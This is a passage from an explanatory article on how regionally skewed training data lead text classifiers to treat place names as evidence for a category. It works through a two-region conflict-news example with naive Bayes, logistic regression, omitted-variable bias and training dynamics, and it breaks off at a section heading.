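# How Regionally Skewed Training Text Misleads Text Classifiers, and What Appears When the Corpus Changes

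## Text classifiers and regional skew in their training data

A text classifier is a model that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, armed conflict or not, or one of ten native languages. Developers usually train it on documents already labeled with the right category. If a region is mentioned mostly in documents from one category, training can make the region's name count as evidence for that category.

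One example comes from native-language identification, the task of inferring a writer's first language from text in a second one. *Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) quotes an English text about a prolonged war that mentions "poland proper". The paper's classifier labelled the writer a native speaker of Polish, probably because of the word "poland", but the writer's first language was Swedish.

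Polish speakers often mentioned Poland in the training texts, but mentioning Poland doesn't make someone a Polish speaker. An association like this, which holds in the training corpus but isn't part of what defines the category, is a *spurious correlation*. It becomes a *shortcut* when a trained model uses it. A *regional cue* is a word or style that reveals a region, such as the word "poland", a nationality or a local spelling. A *content cue* bears on the category itself, as "shelling" does for armed conflict. The Swedish speaker's text also had a content cue, the phrase "we would been", which is an error in how the person writes English.

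### From a document to a category

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe text classification as taking an input x and returning one category y from a fixed list. Many classifiers also return a probability for each category, P(y|x), which is useful when a later decision depends on how likely the answer is to be correct.

Logistic regression is a simple way to get that probability. Each feature of the document (the count of some word, say) has a weight, positive if the feature favours the category and negative if it speaks against it. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds everything up with a constant b, and squeezes the total s into the range from 0 to 1:

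s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and P(yes|x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

In the textbook's film-review example, the total is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The classifier labels a review positive if this probability is above 0.5.

Most newer classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers add a small classifying layer to such a model and then train the whole thing on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The output is again one probability per category. Developers can also skip the labelled examples and prompt a large language model for a label, but Jurafsky and Martin still describe training on labelled data as the most common method.

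Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until the probabilities fit the labels. The usual measure of misfit, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct category. For the film review above, the loss is −log 0.70, or 0.36, if the review is positive, and −log 0.30, or 1.2, if it is negative. *Standard training*, also known as empirical risk minimization, adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over the whole training corpus.

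A classifier learns its weights in small steps. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. Every weight starts at zero, so the first estimate of the probability that the review is positive is 0.5. Each weight then moves by the learning rate (0.1 here) times the error (0.5) times the feature's count. The weight for positive words rises to 0.15, but the weight for negative words also rises, to 0.10, because those words occurred in a positive review. Only negative reviews that contain such words will bring it back down. Similarly, if a town appears in conflict stories, the weight for its name moves towards conflict, and only non-conflict stories about the town will move it back.

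Developers test a trained classifier on a *held-out test set* of labelled documents from the same corpus that were not used in training. They often keep a third portion, the development set, for choosing between versions of the model, so that the test set stays unused until the end. Where labelled documents are scarce, they may instead use cross-validation, which splits the data into, for example, ten parts and uses each part once as the test set. These methods guard against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but the test documents share the corpus's mix of regions and categories.

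### How regional skew enters a corpus

*Regional skew* covers two separate problems: some regions take up more than their share of a corpus, or they appear mostly under certain categories. Suppose a newsroom wants to pick out armed-conflict stories and has a corpus from two regions, A and B. The corpus has four *cells*: conflict and non-conflict stories from each region. If most stories came from A but conflict were equally common in both regions, the name of a town in A would not be evidence for or against conflict, though the classifier might still do badly on B for lack of examples. The name becomes evidence when the stories from A fall mostly in the conflict cell and those from B mostly in the non-conflict cell.

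Ordinary decisions about collecting text can skew a dataset toward certain regions without anyone intending it. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace the country mix of hate-speech datasets partly to their most common source, Twitter, whose users aren't a representative sample of a language's speakers. A single project can also skew the data for a whole language. Jordan dominates the Arabic data because the builders of the largest Arabic dataset looked for users located there.

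News sources are often tied to a region. The protest-news data in *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023) come from papers such as *The Hindu* and the *Times of India* for India, and *People's Daily* and the *South China Morning Post* for China. A stock phrase like "Xinhua reported" can reveal the country even when the text names no city. For social media, *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (Pavalanathan and Eisenstein, 2015) makes a similar distinction between the names of local places and other entities and non-standard words such as "hella" and "yinz". Tweets with GPS coordinates contain more of these local words than tweets located through the user's profile.

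Keyword searches appeal to dataset builders because the category of interest is usually rare. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls it topic-biased sampling when builders start from preset keywords and from political topics reputed to attract abuse. If the keywords are specific to one country, much of the collected text will come from that country. Tonneau and colleagues attribute Chile's prominence in Spanish hate-speech data to one project that searched for Chilean Spanish terms.

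Keywords can also miss a region's cases. For *Cross-context News Corpus for Protest Events related Knowledge Base Construction* (2020), Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues collected news from India, China and South Africa. They note that general lists of protest terms omit "bandh", an Indian word for a kind of shutdown strike. Such lists would also miss a teachers' strike that a paper reported only as empty classrooms. So they drew random samples. Random samples of news contain few protests, however, and when the team needed more it used earlier classifiers to pick out likely protest stories for labelling. That raised the share of protest stories in a batch from around 5 percent to around 70. *Event Coreference Resolution for Contentious Politics Events* (2022) describes topping up a protest corpus this way only where the random samples had too few positive cases. This is sensible, but a country's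 protest share in the corpus can then depend on whether the builders topped it up.

The period a corpus covers matters for similar reasons. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) presents a corpus of Indian news about the protests over the Citizenship Amendment Act and the farmers' protest. Its builders searched for terms like "Farm Laws" and discarded articles from outside set dates. This suits a study of those two events, but if the same articles are pooled with general news from other countries, the combined corpus will disproportionately associate India with protest. Covering a longer period reduces the weight of any single crisis, but the corpus still becomes dated. The archives behind the corpus of Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues, for example, run from about 2000 to 2017.

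Annotators can also introduce regional skew, because the same word can be harmless in one country and offensive in another. Tonneau and colleagues mention the Spanish "fregar", which can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador. They also note that 48 percent of the crowdworkers on one set of English tweets were from Venezuela. When annotators don't know a region, their errors can concentrate in that region's labels. Using local annotators everywhere doesn't fully solve this. Annotators from five countries labelled the same items for *Multi3Hate* (2024), and those in the United States marked fewer of them as hate speech than the others did. So if each region's texts go to its own annotators, the share of texts in each category may differ by region even where the texts do not. The protest-news projects instead used one team for all the countries. Native Turkish speakers living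 in Turkey labelled the English-language news from India, China and South Africa after training in each country's politics.

### Two directions of the error

What the regional cue stands in for depends on what the categories are.

A topic classifier trained on regionally skewed text treats place names as evidence of the topic. For example, a classifier of armed-conflict news might label a story about a new school in region A as conflict because the town's name appeared in many training reports of shelling. The same weights can also give too low a score to a report of a real battle in region B, which is usually quiet.

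A classifier meant to identify a writer's origin from writing style uses topics and place names as proxies for origin. This happened with the Swedish speaker, whose subject matter interfered with the classification.

Whether a word is a legitimate or spurious cue depends on the category being predicted. A local spelling is a distraction for a classifier of conflict news, but it may be useful evidence for one that infers a writer's origin. "Region" also has a different meaning in each task. For conflict news, it is where the story comes from, while in native-language identification it is the place a text is about, rather than where its author is from.

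Hate speech mostly belongs with the topic-like categories, but region should sometimes affect the judgment. "Fregar" may be abusive in one country and innocent in another, so a classifier that ignored region completely would also make mistakes.

### Three kinds of shift

A shortcut does little harm until the link between region and category changes. Such a change is a form of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. Region is a *confounding variable*, a factor linked to both the words and the category. Let X be the words of a document, Y its category and Z its region. Let P stand for proportions in the training corpus and Q for proportions in the later data.

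The distribution of inputs may change, so that P(X) ≠ Q(X), as when floods and elections take up more of the news than before. This is known as covariate shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives the usual further condition that P(Y|X) stays the same, so any particular story would still get the same label as before.

In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the category shares change, so that P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while P(X|Y) is usually assumed to stay the same. For example, conflict stories may become more common overall but still read as they did before.

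The categories may also change within each region, so that P(Y|Z) ≠ Q(Y|Z), as when fighting stops in region A and breaks out in region B. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, call this *confounding shift*. It is the shift that causes errors when a classifier has learned to use region to predict the category. In the protest-news data, 22 percent of the Indian articles and 5 percent of the Chinese ones report a protest, and confounding shift occurs when either percentage changes.

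The relationship between group and label can change without any label shift, which makes the change easy to overlook. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk illustrate this with a disease and two age groups of equal size. In the training data, 20 percent of the younger group and 40 percent of the older group have the disease. Later, the figures are 10 and 50 percent. The overall rate is 30 percent both times, so monitoring only P(Y) would not reveal the change. The same arithmetic applies when the groups are two regions and the label is a news category.

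A change in the mix of regions alone, P(Z), is less serious. Suppose that within each cell the documents read as before. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk then prove that the correct probabilities change according to

Q(y|x,z) ∝ P(y|x,z) × Q(y|z) / P(y|z)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. If the category shares within each region are unchanged, the last fraction equals 1 and the right answer for a story from a known region is what it always was, however many stories each region now sends.

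The correction can be large when the proportions change. Landeiro and Culotta imagine a classifier that infers from tweets whether someone smokes, with gender in place of region. In the training data, 90 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men smoke. Among the later users, only 10 percent of the women smoke, while the men's rate is unchanged. If a woman's tweets justified a probability of 0.95 under the old proportions, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.106, for "smoker" and 0.05 × 0.9/0.1, or 0.45, for "non-smoker". After scaling the two to add up to 1, the probability that she smokes is 0.19, whereas a classifier whose weights reflected the old proportions would still return 0.95.

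Landeiro and Culotta give two reasons to expect shifts of this sort. Labelling is expensive, so training sets tend to be small, and a small set may contain a link between Y and Z by chance. Links can also change over time, so a topic that signals one political affiliation today may signal the opposite one later. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) add a third cause, the deliberate selection of training data. They study confounding shift where Z is the source of a document, which they call provenance shift, and describe a hospital that selects training notes likely to mention substance abuse. Once the classifier is in use, the hospital sends its ordinary notes, far fewer of which mention substance abuse, and the classifier may overestimate how common it is there from the first day.

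## How a skewed mix makes place names predict a category

Suppose the newsroom has labelled 10,000 stories from its two regions, and they fall into the four cells like this:

| | Conflict | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Region B | 200 | 7,800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

A classifier could label every story from A as conflict and every story from B as non-conflict, based on region alone. It would label 1,800 + 7,800 = 9,600 stories correctly, an accuracy of 96 percent.

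The example also includes a content cue, simplified to whether a story contains the word "shelling". In both regions, the word appears in 80 percent of conflict stories and 10 percent of the others (a veteran's obituary, for example). A classifier that used only this cue would be right about 1,600 conflict stories and 7,200 others, or 88 percent of the total. Region is therefore the better predictor in this corpus, even though only the content cue is related to conflict.

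### Adding up the evidence

With naive Bayes, a simple classifier that Jurafsky and Martin describe, we can work out by hand how much each cue counts. The classifier multiplies each category's share of the training corpus by the probability of each feature within that category. This assumes that the features are independent within each category. Real text usually violates this assumption (hence "naive"), but we built the example to satisfy it.

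With only two categories it is easier to work with odds, meaning the probability of conflict divided by the probability of non-conflict. Taking logarithms then turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of conflict = ln [P(conflict) / P(other)] + ln [P(region|conflict) / P(region|other)] + ln [P(cue|conflict) / P(cue|other)]

A positive total favours conflict, a negative one favours the other category, and zero means 50 percent. The terms come straight from the table:

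- Before the classifier looks at the story, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and ln 0.25 = −1.39.
- Region A supplies 1,800 of the 2,000 conflict stories (0.9) but only 200 of the 8,000 others (0.025). The ratio is 36, and ln 36 = +3.58.
- Region B supplies 0.1 of the conflict stories and 0.975 of the others, a ratio of about 0.103, which gives −2.28.
- If the cue is present, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, which gives +2.08.
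- If the cue is absent, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, which gives −1.50.

Take a cricket report from region A. It doesn't contain "shelling", so its total is −1.39 + 3.58 − 1.50 = 0.69, and the logistic formula turns this into a conflict probability of 67 percent. A violent story from region B does contain the word, but its total is −1.39 − 2.28 + 2.08, or about −1.6, and its probability is only 17 percent. These are all four possibilities:

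| Story | Log-odds | Probability of conflict | Conflict stories in the corpus | Other stories in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A, cue present | 4.3 | 98.6% | 1,440 | 20 |
| From A, cue absent | 0.7 | 67% | 360 | 180 |
| From B, cue present | −1.6 | 17% | 160 | 780 |
| From B, cue absent | −5.2 | 0.6% | 40 | 7,020 |

These probabilities are all calculated correctly. The corpus has 540 stories from A without the cue word, and 360 of them are about conflict. If you knew only that a story came from A and lacked the cue word, you would be right to estimate a two-in-three chance that it was about conflict.

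Both rows for A are above 50 percent and both rows for B are below it, so the most accurate classifier for this corpus labels every story by its region. The content cue changes the classifier's confidence but none of its labels. Accuracy stays at 96 percent, and the 400 errors are the 200 quiet stories from A and the 200 conflict stories from B.

Logistic regression fitted to this corpus would also give the region a much larger weight than the content. Its total would be s = −5.17 + 5.86 × (from A) + 3.58 × (cue present).

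The result depends on there being only one content cue. If a second word were as informative as "shelling" and independent of it within each category, a story from B with both words would reach 62 percent, and a cricket report from A with neither would drop to 31 percent. So in a classifier that uses the whole article, the content cues could, in principle, outweigh the region.

But a real article usually contains several regional cues. Suppose a town's name and a nationality always appear together, and only in stories from A. Naive Bayes would count them as separate evidence and add 3.58 twice, raising the cricket report's 67 percent to 98.6 percent. Logistic regression is less prone to this double counting because it fits all its weights together.

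### Omitted-variable bias

So far the classifier has had the region as a feature of its own. Most text classifiers see only the words, and the region gets in through whichever words go with it. Social scientists call this kind of distortion omitted-variable bias, and Landeiro and Culotta use the standard derivation for linear regression to explain it. Let y be 1 for a conflict story and 0 otherwise, let x be 1 if a certain word appears, and let z be 1 if the story comes from region A. Suppose the true relationship is

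y = β0 + β1x + β2z + ε

where ε is random error. Now leave z out. If the region is related to the word by z = δ0 + δ1x + τ, where τ is again random error, substituting this into the first equation gives

y = (β0 + β2δ0) + (β1 + β2δ1)x + (ε + β2τ)

The word's coefficient should be β1, but it comes out as β1 + β2δ1. The bias is β2δ1, where β2 is how strongly the region is tied to conflict and δ1 is how strongly the word is tied to the region.

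In the example, suppose a town's name appears in 30 percent of the stories from A, whatever their category, and never in stories from B. Once you know the region, the name doesn't help predict conflict, so β1 is zero. Conflict makes up 90 percent of A's stories and 2.5 percent of B's, so β2 is 0.875. All the stories with the name come from A, compared with 14.9 percent of the stories without it, so δ1 is 0.851. The bias is 0.875 × 0.851 = 0.74, so a name with no bearing on conflict appears to raise the chance of conflict by 74 percentage points.

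The bias is the product of β2 and δ1, so it is small when either is small. A local spelling that appears in 30 percent of A's stories and 20 percent of B's has a δ1 of only 0.09 and a bias of 0.08. Rebalancing the corpus reduces β2, and masking place names reduces δ1.

Landeiro and Culotta found a case of small δ1 in Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. A classifier could barely predict a reviewer's gender from the review (its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.64). When they changed the correlation between gender and sentiment, the accuracy of their sentiment classifier hardly changed. Place names are a much worse case because they often fully identify the region.

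The bias can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. Suppose "cricket" appears in 4 percent of A's conflict stories and 12 percent of its other stories. In B, where few people play, it appears in 0.5 percent of conflict stories and 1.5 percent of others. The word is three times as common outside conflict news in both regions, but in the whole corpus it appears in 73 of the 2,000 conflict stories (3.7 percent) and 141 of the 8,000 others (1.8 percent). A classifier with no information about region would therefore give "cricket" a positive coefficient for armed conflict.

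Landeiro and Culotta counted reversals like this, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, in a classifier that inferred from tweets whether someone lived in New York or Los Angeles. As they strengthened the link between city and gender, the share of words with a reversed sign rose quickly. The formula is exact only for linear regression, but it is a guide to which words are at risk in logistic regression and neural networks.

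### Where the correlation comes from

The same table of 10,000 stories could have come about in different ways. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) distinguish three: the label produces the feature, the two have a common cause, or the selection of documents creates the link.

A label can cause a feature, such as a place name, to appear in a story. For instance, if a newsroom runs all its war coverage under the standing headline "Crisis in A", each of those stories contains the region's name because an editor had already decided it was about conflict.

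The association probably comes more often from a shared cause. A war in region A brings reporters to its towns, so the towns' names get into the news, and it also makes much of that news about fighting. The names and the category occur together, but renaming a town wouldn't change what the news is about. Here the region is the confounding variable.

The way texts are selected for a corpus can create a correlation that doesn't exist outside it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, the horror genre will seem to predict quality in that dataset.

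Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a simple model of how strong such a link becomes. Imagine that documents with a certain feature are evenly split between two labels, and that whoever builds the dataset discards those with the second label with probability r, drawing a new document each time. The first label's share among documents with the feature then rises from one half to

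1 / (2 − r)

Suppose half of all news stories from region A were about conflict. If a corpus builder discarded eight of every nine non-conflict stories from A, r would be 8/9 and the share of conflict among the remaining stories from A would be 0.9, as in the example. Collecting more stories in the same way wouldn't help, because the expected share doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, and a larger corpus would only make the false link look more certain.

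Grunenwald and colleagues tested all three origins on book reviews (helpful or unhelpful), news articles (four topics) and film plots (thriller or romance). They inserted artificial words into the texts to imitate a label-produced feature and a common cause. For selection, they chose documents in which an existing feature usually agreed with the label. They then reversed the link between feature and label in the test documents. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained the standard way, before and after the reversal.

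| Origin of the link | Book reviews | News topics | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces the feature | 81% → 12% | 81% → 42% | 81% → 15% |
| Common cause | 87% → 50% | 86% → 24% | 74% → 62% |
| Selection of documents | 84% → 54% | 93% → 76% | 79% → 21% |

With standard training, the classifier learned the shortcut in every case, and no origin was consistently the most harmful. A newsroom would probably see smaller drops, because a complete reversal is more extreme than most real changes and the experiment trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model.

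What would break the link between a place name and a category depends on where the link came from. A link that comes from a headline convention lasts until an editor changes the convention, and one that comes from a war lasts until the war ends. But a link that comes from selection can vanish as soon as the classifier is run on stories that nobody selected.

It also affects how to recognise a classifier that ignores the region. Veitch and colleagues prove that, if the category shapes the text, such a classifier's scores must have the same distribution in both regions among stories of the same category. If the text determines the category, and the link between region and category has a common cause, the scores must instead have the same distribution across all stories in each region. Imposing the wrong condition can discard useful information. In the example, a classifier that used only "shelling"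 would flag 80 percent of conflict stories and 10 percent of other stories in each region, so it treats the regions alike. But it would flag 73 percent of all stories from A and 12 percent from B, so a rule requiring equal overall rates would penalise it.

### Shortcut or legitimate base rate?

The reasoning that gives a cricket report a 67 percent chance of being about armed conflict is much like the reasoning doctors use, even though the result looks absurd. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Invariance* that a patient with a positive result on a good test may still be unlikely to have the disease if it is rare among people with that patient's background. They argue that "spurious" features can supply this kind of prior information when the rest of the input is ambiguous. A vague report of "an incident" in region A probably should get a higher conflict score than the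 same report from B. As long as the mix stays the same, ignoring the region in the example would triple the errors, from 400 to 1,200.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make a related argument in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Writers leave out most of the context, and readers fill it in with defaults, such as who the current president is. A model that never learned these defaults would lack knowledge that readers rely on. Defaults can become outdated (Brazil changed its capital in 1960), and Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest that a model without enough context should abstain or ask the user. Their argument therefore supports learning the regional base rate more than it supports always acting on it.

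Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position on the other side. For tasks that require understanding language, they call every correlation between a single word and a label spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive film review, because the surrounding words can always change what "amazing" contributes. They accept that using the correlation helps if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, but object that this is weak evidence that a machine understands them. Their standard is reasonable for testing understanding, but it doesn't help the newsroom much, because it treats "shelling" and the name of a town as equally spurious cues.

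Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Eisenstein is most worried about words like "pizza", which are informative about the label even though changing them would not change it. A town's name in a battle report is the same kind of word, because the event would still be a battle if it happened in another town.

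Recognizing that a place name doesn't define the category requires knowledge of the task, which the corpus doesn't contain. In the 10,000 stories, the only visible difference between the regional cue and the content cue is that the regional one predicts the category better.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) turns this swapping test into two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a document with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a classifier should use it together with its context.

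In conflict news, a town's name, like the director's name, should not affect the label. In hate speech detection, the country can matter, as with "fregar". Like the word "not", it may affect the label but doesn't make a message hateful by itself.

People can often tell easily whether a particular word's correlation with a label is genuine. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. Two annotators who sorted words from film reviews, product reviews and online comments this way agreed on about 96 percent of them, and most disagreements came from slang and abbreviations.

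Wang and Culotta also describe a case where an accurate base rate can still do harm. The names of some ethnic groups are common in toxic comments because those groups are often harassed. A classifier that learns this pattern may flag harmless comments that mention those groups.

Part of the dispute is about what "spurious" means. In statistics it means that a correlation isn't causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that only 12 of 287 machine-learning papers used a causal definition. More common objections were that a correlation wouldn't generalise to new data (44 percent of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36 percent), could cause harm (28 percent) or wasn't one a human would use (18 percent). Some papers gave more than one reason.

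A correlation can fail one of these standards and pass another. In Bell and Wang's example, the brightness of the night helps predict the tide because the moon drives both. The link is spurious in the statistical sense but stable enough to be useful. The regional cue in the newsroom is irrelevant to what makes a story a conflict story, and it generalises only while the fighting stays in the same region.

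The case for using the base rate is therefore strongest when the rates describe the stories the classifier will receive and someone keeps them up to date. Sun and colleagues update the rates using unlabelled documents from the new setting. In their tests on coloured digits and chest X-rays, the updated models did better than models trained to ignore the spurious feature. Their method assumes that documents within each cell stay the same, and they acknowledge that relying on such features at all is forbidden in some uses. The case is much weaker when the 90 percent for region A comes from a keyword search or from topping up the corpus, because the figure then reflects how the builders collected the stories.

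Veitch and colleagues leave the decision to the analyst, who has to consider what the classifier is for. An editor sorting a steady stream of news may be happy with 96 percent accuracy. The same classifier would badly mislead a researcher counting conflict stories in each region, because it would label every story from A as conflict and miss all 200 conflict stories from B.

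## Why training keeps the regional cue even when the content would suffice

The region improved the newsroom classifier's accuracy because it predicted conflict better than "shelling" did. Suppose instead that a content cue separated conflict stories from the rest perfectly. The region would then add nothing to accuracy, but standard training would often still give it weight.

### Why the region allows smaller weights

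Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why classifiers rely on spurious features, using tasks that ought to be easy. In these tasks, the reliable feature always determines the category and is distributed the same way in training and later use. The spurious feature has only two values and is unrelated to the reliable one within each category. The classifier also receives the two features separately, so it doesn't have to disentangle them.

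We can describe the newsroom in the same form. Each story has a content score x, which is positive for conflict and negative for anything else, and a region score z, which is +1 for A and −1 for B. A linear classifier computes wx + vz and labels the story as conflict if the result is above zero. The story's *margin* is that result, with the sign flipped for non-conflict stories, so a positive margin means a correct label.

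If some set of weights classifies every training story correctly, logistic regression trained for long enough approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier. This classifier has the smallest weights, measured by w² + v², that give every story a margin of at least 1.

If every conflict story had a content score of exactly 1 and every other story −1, the maximum-margin classifier would have w = 1 and v = 0. Any weight on the region would raise the margins of the 9,600 stories in the two large cells but lower those of the 400 exceptions (quiet stories from A and conflict stories from B). This classifier maximizes the smallest margin, so the small number of exceptions makes no difference.

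Real stories vary in how clear they are, however, and a cell with thousands of stories will probably include some very unclear ones. Say the least clear story in the large cells has a score of 0.2 (or −0.2), while the least clear exception still has a score of 1 (or −1). A classifier that used only the content would need w = 5 to give the unclear story a margin of 1. But w = 1.67 and v = 0.67 would also do:

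- large cells: 1.67 × 0.2 + 0.67 = 1
- exceptions: 1.67 × 1 − 0.67 = 1

The sum of squares falls from 25 to 3.2, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the region. Both classifiers label the whole training corpus correctly. They differ when fighting breaks out in B and a conflict story from there has a content score of 0.3. The content-only classifier labels it correctly, but the one that uses the region computes 1.67 × 0.3 − 0.67 = −0.17 and labels it non-conflict.

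Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the exceptions by content alone, divided by the size needed for the whole corpus. In the example, r is 1/5. They prove that

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

which puts v between 0.11 and 4 here. As exceptions become rarer, r falls towards 0 and the lower limit rises towards 1. At that point, switching a story's region changes its score by 2, enough to overturn a margin of 1. If the exceptions are as hard to classify as everything else, r is 1 and v has to be zero.

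The argument holds only if larger sets of examples need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and they suspect the reason is that larger sets contain more rare, difficult cases. That seems likely for news too, though their main experiments were on images.

### Memorizing the exceptions

A classifier can also get the exceptions right without learning much about the content. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature determined the label, another on a scale ten times larger agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, and the rest were random noise.

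The model reached 100 percent accuracy on its training data. When the link between the shortcut and the label was reversed, accuracy dropped below 40 percent, and training for 50,000 passes through the data didn't help. The model had used the shortcut for most examples and memorized the exceptions by their noise. In a newsroom, that noise could be the names of people who happen to appear in the 400 exceptional stories. So a classifier that labels all 400 correctly in training may still mislabel the next conflict story from B.

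This model memorized despite having fewer parameters than training examples, although people often blame this kind of memorization on too many parameters. It did need a shortcut feature with a large scale, which a news article may provide by naming its region in several ways. For instance, ten regional words that always appear together have the same effect on a maximum-margin classifier as a single feature with √10 (about 3.2) times the scale.

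### Why gradient descent is slow to discard it

Even where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the region, training usually stops long before reaching that classifier, so the model still relies on the regional shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues call this reliance a *statistical skew*.

In the earlier case where every content score is 1 or −1, both weights start at zero, so every story has the same loss and the same influence on the first step. All 10,000 stories push the content weight up. Of these, 9,600 also push the region weight up and 400 push it down, so the region weight starts growing 92 percent as fast as the content weight.

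The exceptions soon have the smallest margins, and therefore more influence per story. But every story's influence also shrinks as its margin grows. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse (a close relative of cross-entropy), this small example has an exact solution:

w + v = ln(1 + 1.92t) and w − v = ln(1 + 0.08t)

Here t is the number of training steps times the learning rate, for very small steps.

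| t | Content weight w | Region weight v | v / w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.21 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.73 | 1.53 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 8.27 | 1.59 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.88 | 1.59 | 0.12 |

The region weight never goes down. It levels off at about 1.59, and the region matters less only because the content weight keeps growing. A later conflict story from B gets the wrong label if its content score is below v/w, the region weight divided by the content weight. At t = 100, which takes 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, this threshold is 0.41.

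Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, across their easy tasks, the influence of the spurious feature relative to the reliable one shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it stays larger when the training correlation is stronger. To test this effect on its own in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which examples are hardest, so there was no geometric skew, but the networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature. A news corpus with many copies of the same agency report might have a similar problem.

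Content is also often harder to learn than a place name. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small neural network whose label depended on how two features combined, so that neither was informative by itself. A third feature usually agreed with the label, and the network learned it first, at an exponential rate. Once the network classified most examples confidently, learning slowed and the real signal stayed weak. If exceptions, where the third feature disagrees with the label, are extremely rare, accuracy on them approaches zero, even when there is enough data to learn the real signal without the shortcut present. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learns the real signal too, but keeps the shortcut in separate neurons.

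*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of training, that networks learn spurious features faster at first. The problem is worse when the content barely distinguishes the categories. Grunenwald and colleagues found heavier reliance on a shortcut when the categories were similar.

But the shortcut doesn't always decay slowly. In a test on coloured digits, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that a single large update could reset a neuron's growing use of colour. The update was likely triggered by a misclassified exception to the colour pattern. The theory above assumes small steps, so it may overstate how long a shortcut persists at high learning rates.

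### Undertraining in regularized logistic regression

Logistic regression for text usually includes L2 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, to limit overfitting. The penalty also causes *weight undertraining*, in which a strong feature keeps the weights of related features too small. Landeiro and Culotta mention an early self-driving system that learned to steer by a ditch beside the road and then drove poorly on roads without one.

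Suppose "shelling", a town's name and a nationality always appear together in conflict stories, and their weights must add 4 to the log-odds. If "shelling" has the whole weight, the sum of squared weights is 4² = 16. If the three words share the weight equally, the sum is 3 × 1.33² = 5.3, so the equal split has a smaller penalty. With a constant of −2, a story containing all three words has a conflict probability of 88 percent under either weighting. But a story from B that contains only "shelling" gets 34 percent under the equal split, compared with 88 percent if "shelling" has the full weight.

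Real words don't overlap this neatly, but the effect is visible in fitted models. In one version of Landeiro and Culotta's New York or Los Angeles classifier, 90 percent of the New Yorkers in the training data were men. To weaken words tied to gender, they added the user's gender as an extra feature. The weights of words like "makeup" and "bff" fell almost to zero, while those of "brooklyn" and "dodgers" fell only a little. In the newsroom, the strong feature is the region, and "shelling" is closely tied to it because most of the fighting is in A. Undertraining would therefore weaken a word the classifier will need in B.

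Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2005), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, trained separate models on subsets of the features and combined them, so that the strongest features couldn't crowd out the rest in every model. On two language tasks, the combination did better than one model trained on all the features.

### How fine-tuning changes the meaning of a word

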